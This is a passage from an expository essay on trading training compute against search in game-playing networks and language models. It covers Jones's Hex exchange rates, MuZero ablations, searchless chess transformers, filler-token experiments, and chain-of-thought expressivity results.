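2. A tree search, guided by the network, looks for better moves in those positions.
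3. Training adjusts the network to match what the search found.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

AlphaZero learns in much the same way, except that it also uses the search to choose the moves in its practice games. Each search produces a stronger policy than the network does on its own, as Jones explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), and the network learns from that policy.

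The network learns from how often the search visited each move. If $N(s,a)$ and $N(s)$ are the visit counts from the search formula, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the network's probability for move $a$ from $s$ (here a position, not a cost), training reduces

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The value network learns from who eventually won, as Sandmann and colleagues explain in their account of Leela's training.

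In the Nim search described earlier, the policy network gave a probability of 0.7 to the losing move A and 0.3 to the winning move B. After fifteen simulations, A had 2 visits and B had 13, so the training targets are 2/15 (0.13) for A and 13/15 (0.87) for B. $L$ is 1.09 with the original probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.39 when the network's probabilities match the targets. A network that has learned these targets plays B without searching. If it does search, it examines B first and can use its simulations on the moves that follow.

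Anthony and colleagues compared training a network on the search's visit counts with the simpler method of training it only on the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can concentrate on the positions where a mistake would do more harm.

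When Anthony and colleagues used their best imitating network to guide a new search, the guided search won 97% of games against the plain search. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but the extra time explains little of the advantage, because a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

This result is a problem for the claim that only timing differs. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search plans from one position and produces nothing that applies to other positions, whereas a network can generalize. The guided search benefited from 400,000 earlier searches of other positions. Moving computing from the game to training therefore also changes what the computing is used for, because work done in advance can help answer many questions.

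### Exchange rates between training and search

Jones measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He then took snapshots trained on the largest board and varied the size of their search trees from 1 to 512 positions per move.

A player with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same playing strength. At this rate, a player that needs to search 450 positions per move would need 30 after ten times as much training, and 2 after a hundred times as much. This trade-off held down to a tree with a single position, which involves no search. In effect, Jones measured some of the equal-performance curves on Newell's chart.

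The exchange rate compares multiples of compute, not amounts. Suppose the original training uses as much compute as a million of the searches the player makes during play. Ten times as much training uses the compute of nine million more searches, and saves 14/15 of a search on each move. By the break-even rule, the savings equal the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. Jones had expected computing during play to take much less compute than training, and was at first surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

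Jones also found that a player with twice as much training as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computing, and the highest number won. If Hex worked like this, it would hardly matter when a player drew its numbers, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar benefits from training in Connect Four and Pentago. It repeats Jones's exchange rate but does not test it on another game. On the boards Jones used, a network can learn to play almost perfectly within about three hours on one graphics card, so training may replace search less easily in harder games.

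In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested where search helps most. They studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of using the rules. Their eight tasks included video games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. They turned search on or off at different stages and scaled the results so that an untrained network scored 0% and the full program 100%.

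| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To set the targets the network learned from | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and when choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searches done during training. Searching during the test was crucial in only two of the tasks, Go and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The training searches didn't have to be deep, since looking just two steps ahead produced reasonably strong networks even in Go and Sokoban.

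These results support the timing view for most of the tasks, but other tests showed that search cannot always make up for poor preparation. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that examined every action in order and ignored the policy network's preferences. Performance fell sharply, and in Sokoban the program would have done much better by playing the policy network's choice without searching. The value network was probably least accurate for actions the policy rarely took, and the new search spent much of its time on those. In a maze game, searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat on unfamiliar mazes, but the program still did much worse than one trained on them.

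### The same exchange in language models

Language models can similarly reason at length during training so that they can answer briefly later. Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PaceReasoner*, trained models to answer both with and without written reasoning. For each question, a model wrote fifteen responses, some long and some short. Training rewarded the short responses for matching the most common answer among the long ones, without using the correct answers. The short responses contained little or no reasoning, averaging 24 tokens before the final answer in the model below.

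| Test | Accuracy with long reasoning | Accuracy with short answers |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 77.2% | 39.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.7% | 39.1% |

In a model with 4 billion parameters, short answers did as well or nearly as well as long reasoning on the two multiple-choice tests. The match on GPQA-Diamond is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. On the mathematics tests, short answers scored barely half as well as long reasoning, or worse.

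The gap in mathematics is striking because Jia and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same questions, so even a table of the model's own long answers would have scored well. The model did not keep most of the benefit of long reasoning when it answered instantly, though a larger model or a different training method might close the gap. One likely reason for the gap is that each step in a mathematics problem depends on the result of the one before, and a forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence.

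The results of earlier thinking can also go into the prompt. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, gave an AI coding agent records of a model's attempts at 35 to 50 tasks of one kind. The agent looked for common mistakes and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice, called a "skill". They then added the skill to the model's instructions and turned the model's reasoning off.

In one household simulation, the model had to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Without the skill, it put the tomato in uncooled and then looked around until it ran out of steps. With the skill's rule that a word like "cool" calls for an action, the model completed the task.

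On new tasks, skills recovered between 55% and all of the benefit GPT-5.4-mini got from reasoning, and on two of four benchmarks they did better than reasoning. Anyone can read the stored skills, which are general procedures, closer to the binary-sum rule than to a table of moves. The benchmarks had only 40 or 50 test tasks each, and results for a second model were more mixed, with the skill making it worse on one benchmark.

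Writing a skill cost between \$1.28 and \$2.44. For telephone support, the skill saved 1,546 output tokens per task compared with reasoning. At \$4 per million output tokens, that saves about 0.6 cents per task, so a \$2.44 skill pays for itself after about 395 tasks. But the model completed 33.3% of these tasks with the skill and 45.0% with reasoning. Under the corrected break-even rule, the skill never pays for itself if completing a task is worth more than about 5 cents, because the lost successes are then worth more than the saved tokens. Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to long chains of case-specific decisions that no fixed set of instructions can anticipate.

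Training can even happen after the question arrives. In *Policy of Thoughts*, Jiao, Xian and colleagues (2026) had a model search for a program that solves a coding problem, and scored each attempt by the share of tests it passed. If no attempt passed all the tests, they used the scores to train a small addition to the model's weights, then searched again with the adjusted model. They discarded the addition after each problem. Across five sets of coding problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% with a single attempt, 57.1% with the best search method that left the weights fixed, and 64.0% with Policy of Thoughts.

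Computing is amortized when the system reuses the result for many questions, wherever it stores that result. So a change to the weights isn't always amortization. The temporary weights are used for one problem and then discarded, much like a search tree, while a skill can be used for every later task of the same kind without changing the weights.

### A table that answers everything

The timing view faces a well-known objection. If it makes no difference when the computing happens, a system that has prepared every possible answer reasons as well as any other. The philosopher Ned Block described such a system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write out every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and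 prints the next line.

The machine could pass for a person throughout the hour, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He used the example to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, not only on what the system does or could do.

A defender of the timing view can reply that the reasoning happened when the programmers wrote the conversations. That is true, but it means a system can give an answer that results from reasoning without having reasoned itself.

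The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a different reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), based on the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Suppose a judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. After $k$ turns, the table needs a reply for each of $1{,}000^k$ possible histories. That is $10^{15}$ entries after five turns and $10^{90}$ after thirty, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A machine of realistic size that can hold a long conversation on any subject can't be using such a table, so it must have a more compact way to produce its replies.

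Block anticipated the objection that nobody could build his machine, and answered that it only has to be logically possible. He is right that the machine's impossible size doesn't show that it would be intelligent, so his example still counts against any definition of reasoning based only on answers. Aaronson's argument is more useful for judging real systems because it can rule out a complete table. But it doesn't show that whatever replaces the table is reasoning, since a player can apply even Bouton's compact rule for Nim by rote.

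Chess has real tables of this kind, called endgame tablebases. They record the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate, as the Nim search worked backwards from empty heaps. A program with a tablebase can play these endings perfectly by looking up the positions its moves lead to. In one seven-piece ending, White can force checkmate in 549 moves against the best defence.

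| Pieces on the board, including kings | Approximate number of positions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion |
| 7 | 424 trillion |

The timing view describes the computation behind a chess endgame tablebase very well, since one enormous search builds the table and each later move takes almost no computing. But looking up a move is still clearly recall, even though it gives the same results as an exhaustive search. Lookup is also limited to positions in the table. A seven-piece tablebase has no entry for a position with eight pieces, while the procedure that built it could work out the answer with enough time and memory.

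In the table above, each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by more than a hundred. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and there are roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions, so nobody will build a complete tablebase for chess. A network like Leela's stores far fewer numbers than a seven-piece tablebase has positions. It can still give an instant move with any number of pieces on the board, but the move isn't always right.

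## How much search a network can store

Even without a complete tablebase, a chess network might store most of what a search would find. The four views differ on how far this can go. If reasoning is search done on the spot, a network that doesn't search should keep failing where the right move depends on working out a particular line, however long it trains. If everything in the weights is memory, the network should do well on positions from its training and much worse on new ones. If an instant answer can be reasoned, the network should play well on new positions too, as long as the necessary look-ahead fits into one forward pass. The timing view leads to the strongest prediction, that enough training can replace any amount of search.

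### A chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to copy a search program, the chess engine Stockfish 16, into a network. They took about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The searches took about 8,864 days, or 24 years, of computing time.

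A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these values. Given a position and one legal move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance, from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move (usually about 30) and plays the one with the highest expected winning chance. It does not play out any replies.

Ruoss and colleagues entered the network in a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. They also gave every player 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

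| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | none | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| Leela's policy network alone | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's value network alone | none | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,470 | 95.6% |
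| Stockfish, the teacher | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but it was weaker in games. By the Elo formula, it would score about 27% against AlphaZero with search and 9% against its own teacher, counting a draw as half a win. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between different programs, because AlphaZero and Leela learned from self-play and received the earlier moves of a game as input, while their network received only the current position.

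The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. The two ratings may not be on the same scale, because people rarely play against programs on the site. People also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and punish small mistakes.

This player is not quite searchless, because it generates about 30 candidate moves after it sees the position and compares their scores, which is a very shallow search. A network that outputs a move in one pass is a cleaner test, and Ruoss and colleagues trained one with 9 million parameters. With the same number of training examples, it was 252 Elo points weaker than a network of the same size that scored each move. They suspect that much of the difference comes from the training data, since Stockfish's chosen move carries less information than its evaluation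 of the whole position. Leela's policy network supports this explanation. It also chooses a move in one pass, but it learned from a search's full distribution over moves and was only seven Elo points behind the 270-million-parameter network.

### Why a table of positions can't explain the result

Of the positions in ordinary test games, 14.7% also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves. But only 133 of the 10,000 puzzles (1.33%) began from a position in the training data. The network solved about 9,540 puzzles, so at least 9,400 of those it solved began from positions that were not in the training data.

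The network is also too small to hold its training data as a list. The data contained about 57 move values for each parameter. Even if every parameter used 32 bits, the network would have a little more than half a bit for each value, and it takes 7 bits to record which of the 128 ranges a value falls in. The network could store this much only by exploiting regularities that many positions share.

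Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter network on chess positions repeated as often as they occur in real games, so it saw common openings many times. It solved 49.9% of the puzzles, while the same kind of network trained with the duplicates removed solved 83.3%. If the network's skill were remembering particular positions, we would expect repetition to do less damage, although puzzles rarely come from common openings and so favour the more varied training.

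The network might still rely on a looser kind of memory, judging a new position by its resemblance to old ones. Jenner and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead inside Leela suggests that a chess network can do more than that, but Ruoss and colleagues tested how their network played, not how it computed its values. The simple recall view predicts that a network will do badly on new positions, which is wrong for chess. The recall view remains possible only if it counts any learned pattern as memory.

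### What the network failed to learn from its teacher

The timing view does not easily explain the gap of 412 Elo points between the network and its teacher. Larger networks came closer, but the gains shrank. Increasing the size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling it added 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether still larger networks would close the gap.

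Giving the teacher, Stockfish, more time to search didn't help a smaller network trained on one million games. The network solved 84.0% of the puzzles when Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each move, and 83.3% when it spent 0.5 seconds. Almost nothing Stockfish found in the extra time reached the network. A larger network might have learned more, and the puzzles may have been too easy to show an improvement.

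They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, since looking further ahead may take more layers, as in the maze example. Two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, four solved 40.5%, eight solved 79.5%, sixteen solved 81.3% and 32 solved 79.5%. The overall improvement up to sixteen layers fits the idea that the network looks ahead during the pass, but other explanations are possible. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so a single training run is not very reliable. When the total size is fixed, a deeper network has narrower layers, which may be why 32 layers brought no further gain.

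Strong human players who reviewed the network's games found that it made occasional tactical mistakes, and that it usually lost to other programs because of a single one. In one game, it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White then pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to take it on the next move. A search only a few moves deep would have found this reply. People who equate reasoning with search would predict this failure, because the refutation depended on exact details of one position, and the network's general judgement of the capture was wrong.

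The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a winning chance. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all of these as 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in thirty had the same value. The highest of the 128 ranges also covers everything above about 99.2%. In an overwhelming position, several moves can therefore look equally good. In one game, a small version of the network passed over a mate in three for a move that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won if the network had followed through, but it has no record of its previous moves and may switch plans on the next turn. It can stay in a winning position for a long time without making progress, and each extra move is another chance to make a mistake.

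Nim doesn't have this problem. A player who knows only which positions are won can always finish a won game, because every move removes at least one object and the game must end. Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a player also needs to know which winning moves bring the end closer. An endgame tablebase can include that information by listing the distance to mate. The training labels here did not preserve it, so the failure is not purely a result of playing without search. Ruoss and colleagues still used search in their remedy. When the network and Stockfish both gave each of the network's top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

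### A fortress that Stockfish misjudged

Stored knowledge can also give the right answer when a very large search doesn't. In chess, a fortress is an arrangement of defending pieces that the stronger side can't break through, however large its advantage. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a computer championship game in which Leela, using a network they had trained, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position.

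The paper's largest network, which has 243 million parameters, evaluated a position from this game without searching. It put 92.8% of its probability on moving the king to g7, the only move that draws, and estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3% and of a loss at 21.5%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and gave a score of +7. Its score then stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves.

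Fortresses are hard for search because the stronger side keeps its extra material in every line, so every line looks good until the lack of progress becomes obvious much later. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side, or 100 turns in total, without a capture or a pawn move. If Stockfish had considered only three moves at every turn, searching 11 billion positions would have let it look about 21 turns ahead.

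The network learned its estimates from the final results of hundreds of millions of games that programs had played against themselves. Its estimate for a fortress position could therefore reflect how those games ended, far beyond the reach of a search from that position. In this case the network had stored something that the search could not find, so "a stored copy of a search" would describe it poorly.

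This is one position, chosen by the people who built the network, and Leela was searching when it played the game. A second example, from another game against Stockfish, includes a better check. Leela played a pawn move that trapped a white rook, and Monroe and Chalmers's network also preferred this move without search, giving it a probability of 37%. When they removed a white pawn that the trap depended on, the probability fell to 4.8%. The network was responding to the pawn that made the trap work, not just to the general look of the position.

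*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), their later account of the design, focuses on measured strength and omits the fortress. It compares a new 191-million-parameter network with an older Leela network of about the same size and with Ruoss and colleagues' network, whose rating it keeps at 2,299.

| Player, all without search | Runs of the network per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
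|---|---|---|---|
| New network, choosing by policy | one | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| New network, choosing by value | one for each legal move | 2,466 | 97.2% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | one for each legal move | 2,299 | 94.2% |
| Older Leela network, by policy | one | 2,096 | 82.1% |
| Older Leela network, by value | one for each legal move | 2,168 | 92.5% |

The new network beat the 2024 network in one pass, with about a fifty-sixth of the arithmetic, which largely answers the worry about comparing thirty candidates. When the new network did compare candidates, its rating was 2,466, almost the same as AlphaZero's 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. The ratings come from separate tournaments, so the comparison is rough, but a network can apparently now store as much chess as AlphaZero's older network and a modest search could produce together. Leela with 400 simulations is still about 400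 points stronger.

Monroe and colleagues also played the new network against the older one with both guiding a full search. In 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the new network led by 112, 111 and 105 points. Without search, its lead was 278 points by policy and 298 by value. Search therefore seems to have made up for more than half of the older network's weakness, although the opponents and openings differed between the two tests. Quadrupling the thinking time barely reduced the remaining gap. Search can replace stored knowledge in these programs only up to a point, and the strongest ones use plenty of both.

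### Mathematics without written working

A chessboard always has 64 squares, but questions for a language model can be any length and need any number of steps. This makes it easier to find the point where instant answers fail in language models than in chess.

Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how well models do mathematics when they have to answer immediately. He used 907 fairly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with six to eight numbers. For Anthropic's models, he started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to write the number next.

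In some tests he added filler after the problem, which was just a count from 1 up to 100 or 300. In others he repeated the problem several times. Neither gave the model any new information. Claude Opus 4.5 had these results:

| What came before the answer | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| The problem once | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| The problem and a count | 51.0% | 58.7% |
| The problem repeated 5 or 10 times | 51.2% | 59.8% |

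The same model solved 90.6% of the competition mathematics problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It solved half as many without any written reasoning, and filler recovered only a small part of the difference.

Recall could explain these scores if the model had seen the answers in training. Greenblatt found that on several well-known problem sets, Opus 4.5 was right 80–90% of the time without writing out any steps, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model working out the answers would do worse on harder problems, so he took this as a sign of memorization and didn't use those sets. On the problems he kept, the model's success fell steadily as difficulty rose, though he thinks some of these problems may still resemble ones it had memorized.

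Greenblatt also expressed the scores as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. He asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a selective American mathematics contest. With each problem repeated five times, the model solved about half of the problems it had estimated would take three to four minutes. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). Once a model is capable enough to benefit, repeating the problem makes its time horizon about 1.3 times as long. These results measure what the model can do, based on its own estimates of human speed, and don't show how it arrives at an answer.

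Counting to 300 helps a model with mathematics because each extra token adds another set of activations at every layer, and the final token can draw on all of them. But the filler is fixed in advance, so the model can't use it to record a result and build on it. The model can therefore do more computations in parallel, but the longest chain in which each computation depends on the last still runs from the first layer to the final one.

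That fits the larger gain on arithmetic, where a model can work out separate brackets in parallel. Greenblatt says his results leave open whether filler helps with anything except arithmetic. Many models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did not improve with filler. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, though repeating the problem did improve its score.

### Carrying out a plan with and without thinking

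Competition problems require a model both to find a method and to carry it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires only the second. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. The model then received a list of words and had to add up their numbers. It needed no knowledge from training and had nothing to plan, because the list specified which words to look up and in what order.

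One test measured the longest list of words that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time in a single reply. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even the largest, which had about a trillion parameters. Models that reasoned first did far better.

| Model | Wrote out its thinking | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | fewer than 4 |
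| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, so those two rows are the closest comparison. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

Long lists demand extraordinary reliability. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

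$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

To complete 2,176 steps 80% of the time, $p$ must be about 0.9999, or roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps. For 432 steps, one mistake in 2,000 is good enough. This difference in error rate would be invisible on short questions, but it allows a list five times longer to be completed with the same 80% success rate.

These results matter for the view that reasoning is search, because the task involves no search. Each step has one correct action and no alternatives to compare it with. Thinking still raised the limit from a handful of steps to hundreds or thousands. So when a language model does better after thinking, that alone is not evidence that it tried out alternatives, since it may only have used the thinking to store intermediate results.

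Keeping the total was not quite enough, either. In another experiment, the models received one word per turn and wrote down the new total each time, with no other working. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested this way, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns the chance that it had made no mistakes was below 50%. Part of the reason is that the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by planting errors in the conversation history, which lowered accuracy on later turns even for very large models. Thinking versions of Qwen3, which worked out each new turn without referring back to their previous answers, did not have this weakness.

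A single pass could in principle add more than six numbers, because addition can happen in parallel. A network could add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting totals in pairs, and so on, which would handle 2,176 numbers in twelve rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task is parallelizable in theory, and say that their results describe current models, not limits of the design. Special training might raise the six-number figure considerably.

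### The limit on steps in one pass

Other tasks seem to set a real limit. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up after a long list of swaps, each between two cups. Someone can follow the list from the beginning, or combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, as with addition. Combining takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while a network has a fixed number of layers, so it will fail on a long enough list unless there is a quicker method.

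Circuits with a fixed number of layers can add lists of numbers of any length, if they have enough gates and each gate can count how many of its inputs are on. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside this class. Most researchers think that the cup problem lies outside it, but nobody has proved this.

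Writing out the steps removes the difficulty. After each swap, the model writes down the current order of the cups, which is one of 5! = 120 possibilities. The next forward pass only has to read that order and the next instruction. The model can make as many of these easy passes as the list requires.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. The table below adds the case of unlimited steps, from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

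| Written steps for a question of $n$ tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | at most the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| about $\log n$ | at most problems that need only logarithmic memory, a class not far above $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| about $n$ | every task that tracks a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
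| unlimited | anything a computer can solve |

A few written steps therefore add little. For many sequential problems, the model seems to need a number of steps proportional to the length of the question. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states Merrill and Sabharwal's general result in terms of running time. If $\mathrm{CoT}(r)$ stands for the problems a transformer can solve with about $r$ written steps, then

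$$\mathrm{TIME}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r^2 + n^2)$$

$\mathrm{TIME}(r)$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, solves in about $r$ steps. The tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. With a question of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 written steps, a transformer can do whatever the machine does in about 1,000 steps, but nothing that takes the machine much more than two million. In the proof of the lower bound, the transformer imitates the machine. Each written token records one step, and the transformer finds the machine's position on its tape by adding up the earlier movements.

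These theorems are about idealized transformers. The number of layers stays fixed while questions grow without limit, and numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. Attention is "saturated", meaning that it spreads equally over only the highest-scoring tokens. The proofs also modify how activations are rescaled between layers. Real models have fixed precision, softer attention and a maximum text length. But the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues for finite precision, in which written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

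Chess on an ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so these theorems don't rule out a network that plays perfectly in one pass, though it may have to be impractically large. On ever larger boards, perfect play provably takes exponential time, so even a polynomial number of written steps would not be enough.

The theory is a serious problem for the timing view. If the cup problem is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, no training can prepare a fixed network to answer it in one pass for lists of every length. A table could cover lists up to some chosen length, but there are ten possible swaps at each step, so lists of 20 swaps would need $10^{20}$ entries. Some computing has to happen after the question arrives. But the theory doesn't show that this computing must be a search, and following the cups doesn't involve considering alternatives.

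Merrill and Sabharwal add that proving what a transformer can express does not prove what it will learn. Their upper limits apply to every possible set of weights, so they also limit what training can produce. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. For example, Zhou and Riis's Nim program never learned parity through self-play, even though parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

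## Whether reasoning models search when they write out their thinking

Written steps let a transformer carry out longer calculations, such as following a list of cup swaps, but that involves no search. A reasoning model's chain of thought often does look like a search, because the model tries an idea, writes that it doesn't work, and goes back to try another. Yet a single policy produces all of this text, token by token, from what it learned in training. The text could be a real search or a learned imitation of one, or it could help the model for reasons that have little to do with its content.

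A written search has to meet four conditions. In the 24 puzzle, for example, a solver has to:

- keep correct track of which numbers are left after each step;
- open more than one way to continue;
- abandon lines that fail;
- give an answer that depends on what it found along the way.

AlphaZero meets these conditions because ordinary program code stores its tree and picks the move. A language model has only its activations and the text so far. Readers can check the first three conditions in the text, at least for a simple puzzle. The fourth is harder to check, because a model could write out a good search and then give the answer it would have given without the search.

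### Teaching a model to search in text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on written records of searches, including the mistakes. They used Countdown, a general version of the 24 puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target between 10 and 100. The player has 24 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers times four operations), 12 second steps and 4 third steps, which makes 1,152 possible sequences.

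They wrote twelve simple search programs to produce the records, using rough rules to decide which branches to keep. One record in this format is a search for 18 from the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search tries five first steps, including 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. From there it tries five second steps, including 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. It then tries five second steps from each of the other four first steps without reaching 18, so it returns to 30 and 12 and subtracts to get 18. By then the record contains 30 partial results. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

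Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch. They trained the first on 500,000 search records, of which only 57% reached a solution, and the second on direct solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of problems and the second solved 25.73%.

The model trained on searches also writes much more for each problem, so this comparison doesn't show that searching in text is better than guessing repeatedly. If the other model had three independent attempts at each problem, each with a 25.73% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts would help less because some problems are much harder than others, but they could still reduce or eliminate the search-trained model's advantage.

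The records show that the model met the first three conditions fairly well. Its error rate in exploring states was 0.8%, and it made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. It did slightly worse than the average of the programs that taught it, but they had an easier job because ordinary code did their arithmetic and kept track of the numbers. The model also didn't simply copy one of the twelve programs, since its closest match scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 means visiting exactly the same states.

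Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding searches that succeeded. This raised its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the method. They gave the improved models 10,000 problems that none of the twelve programs could solve, and the models solved about 4% of them. In these cases, the models can't have been repeating a successful search by one of those programs. The achievement is modest, though, because the programs failed by discarding useful branches, and a program that tried all 1,152 sequences would have solved every solvable problem.

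### A chess model that writes its own search tree

Chess has too many possible move sequences to try them all. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model trained on game data. In external search, a separate program runs the search and queries the model. In internal search, the model writes out the whole search in one reply.

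Their 2.7-billion-parameter model can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each, and write the position that follows a move. The external program was a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's, except that the model supplied the legal moves and new positions instead of a chess engine. This search only works if the model tracks the board reliably. On randomly generated boards unlike those in ordinary games, the model wrote the new position correctly 99.6% of the time.

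| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,923 | – |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the searching versions are not accurate, because the scale comes from fast games, which a player that takes twelve minutes per move could not play. But search clearly improved play, since the gap between no search and 2,000 simulations was 340 points in their own tournament.

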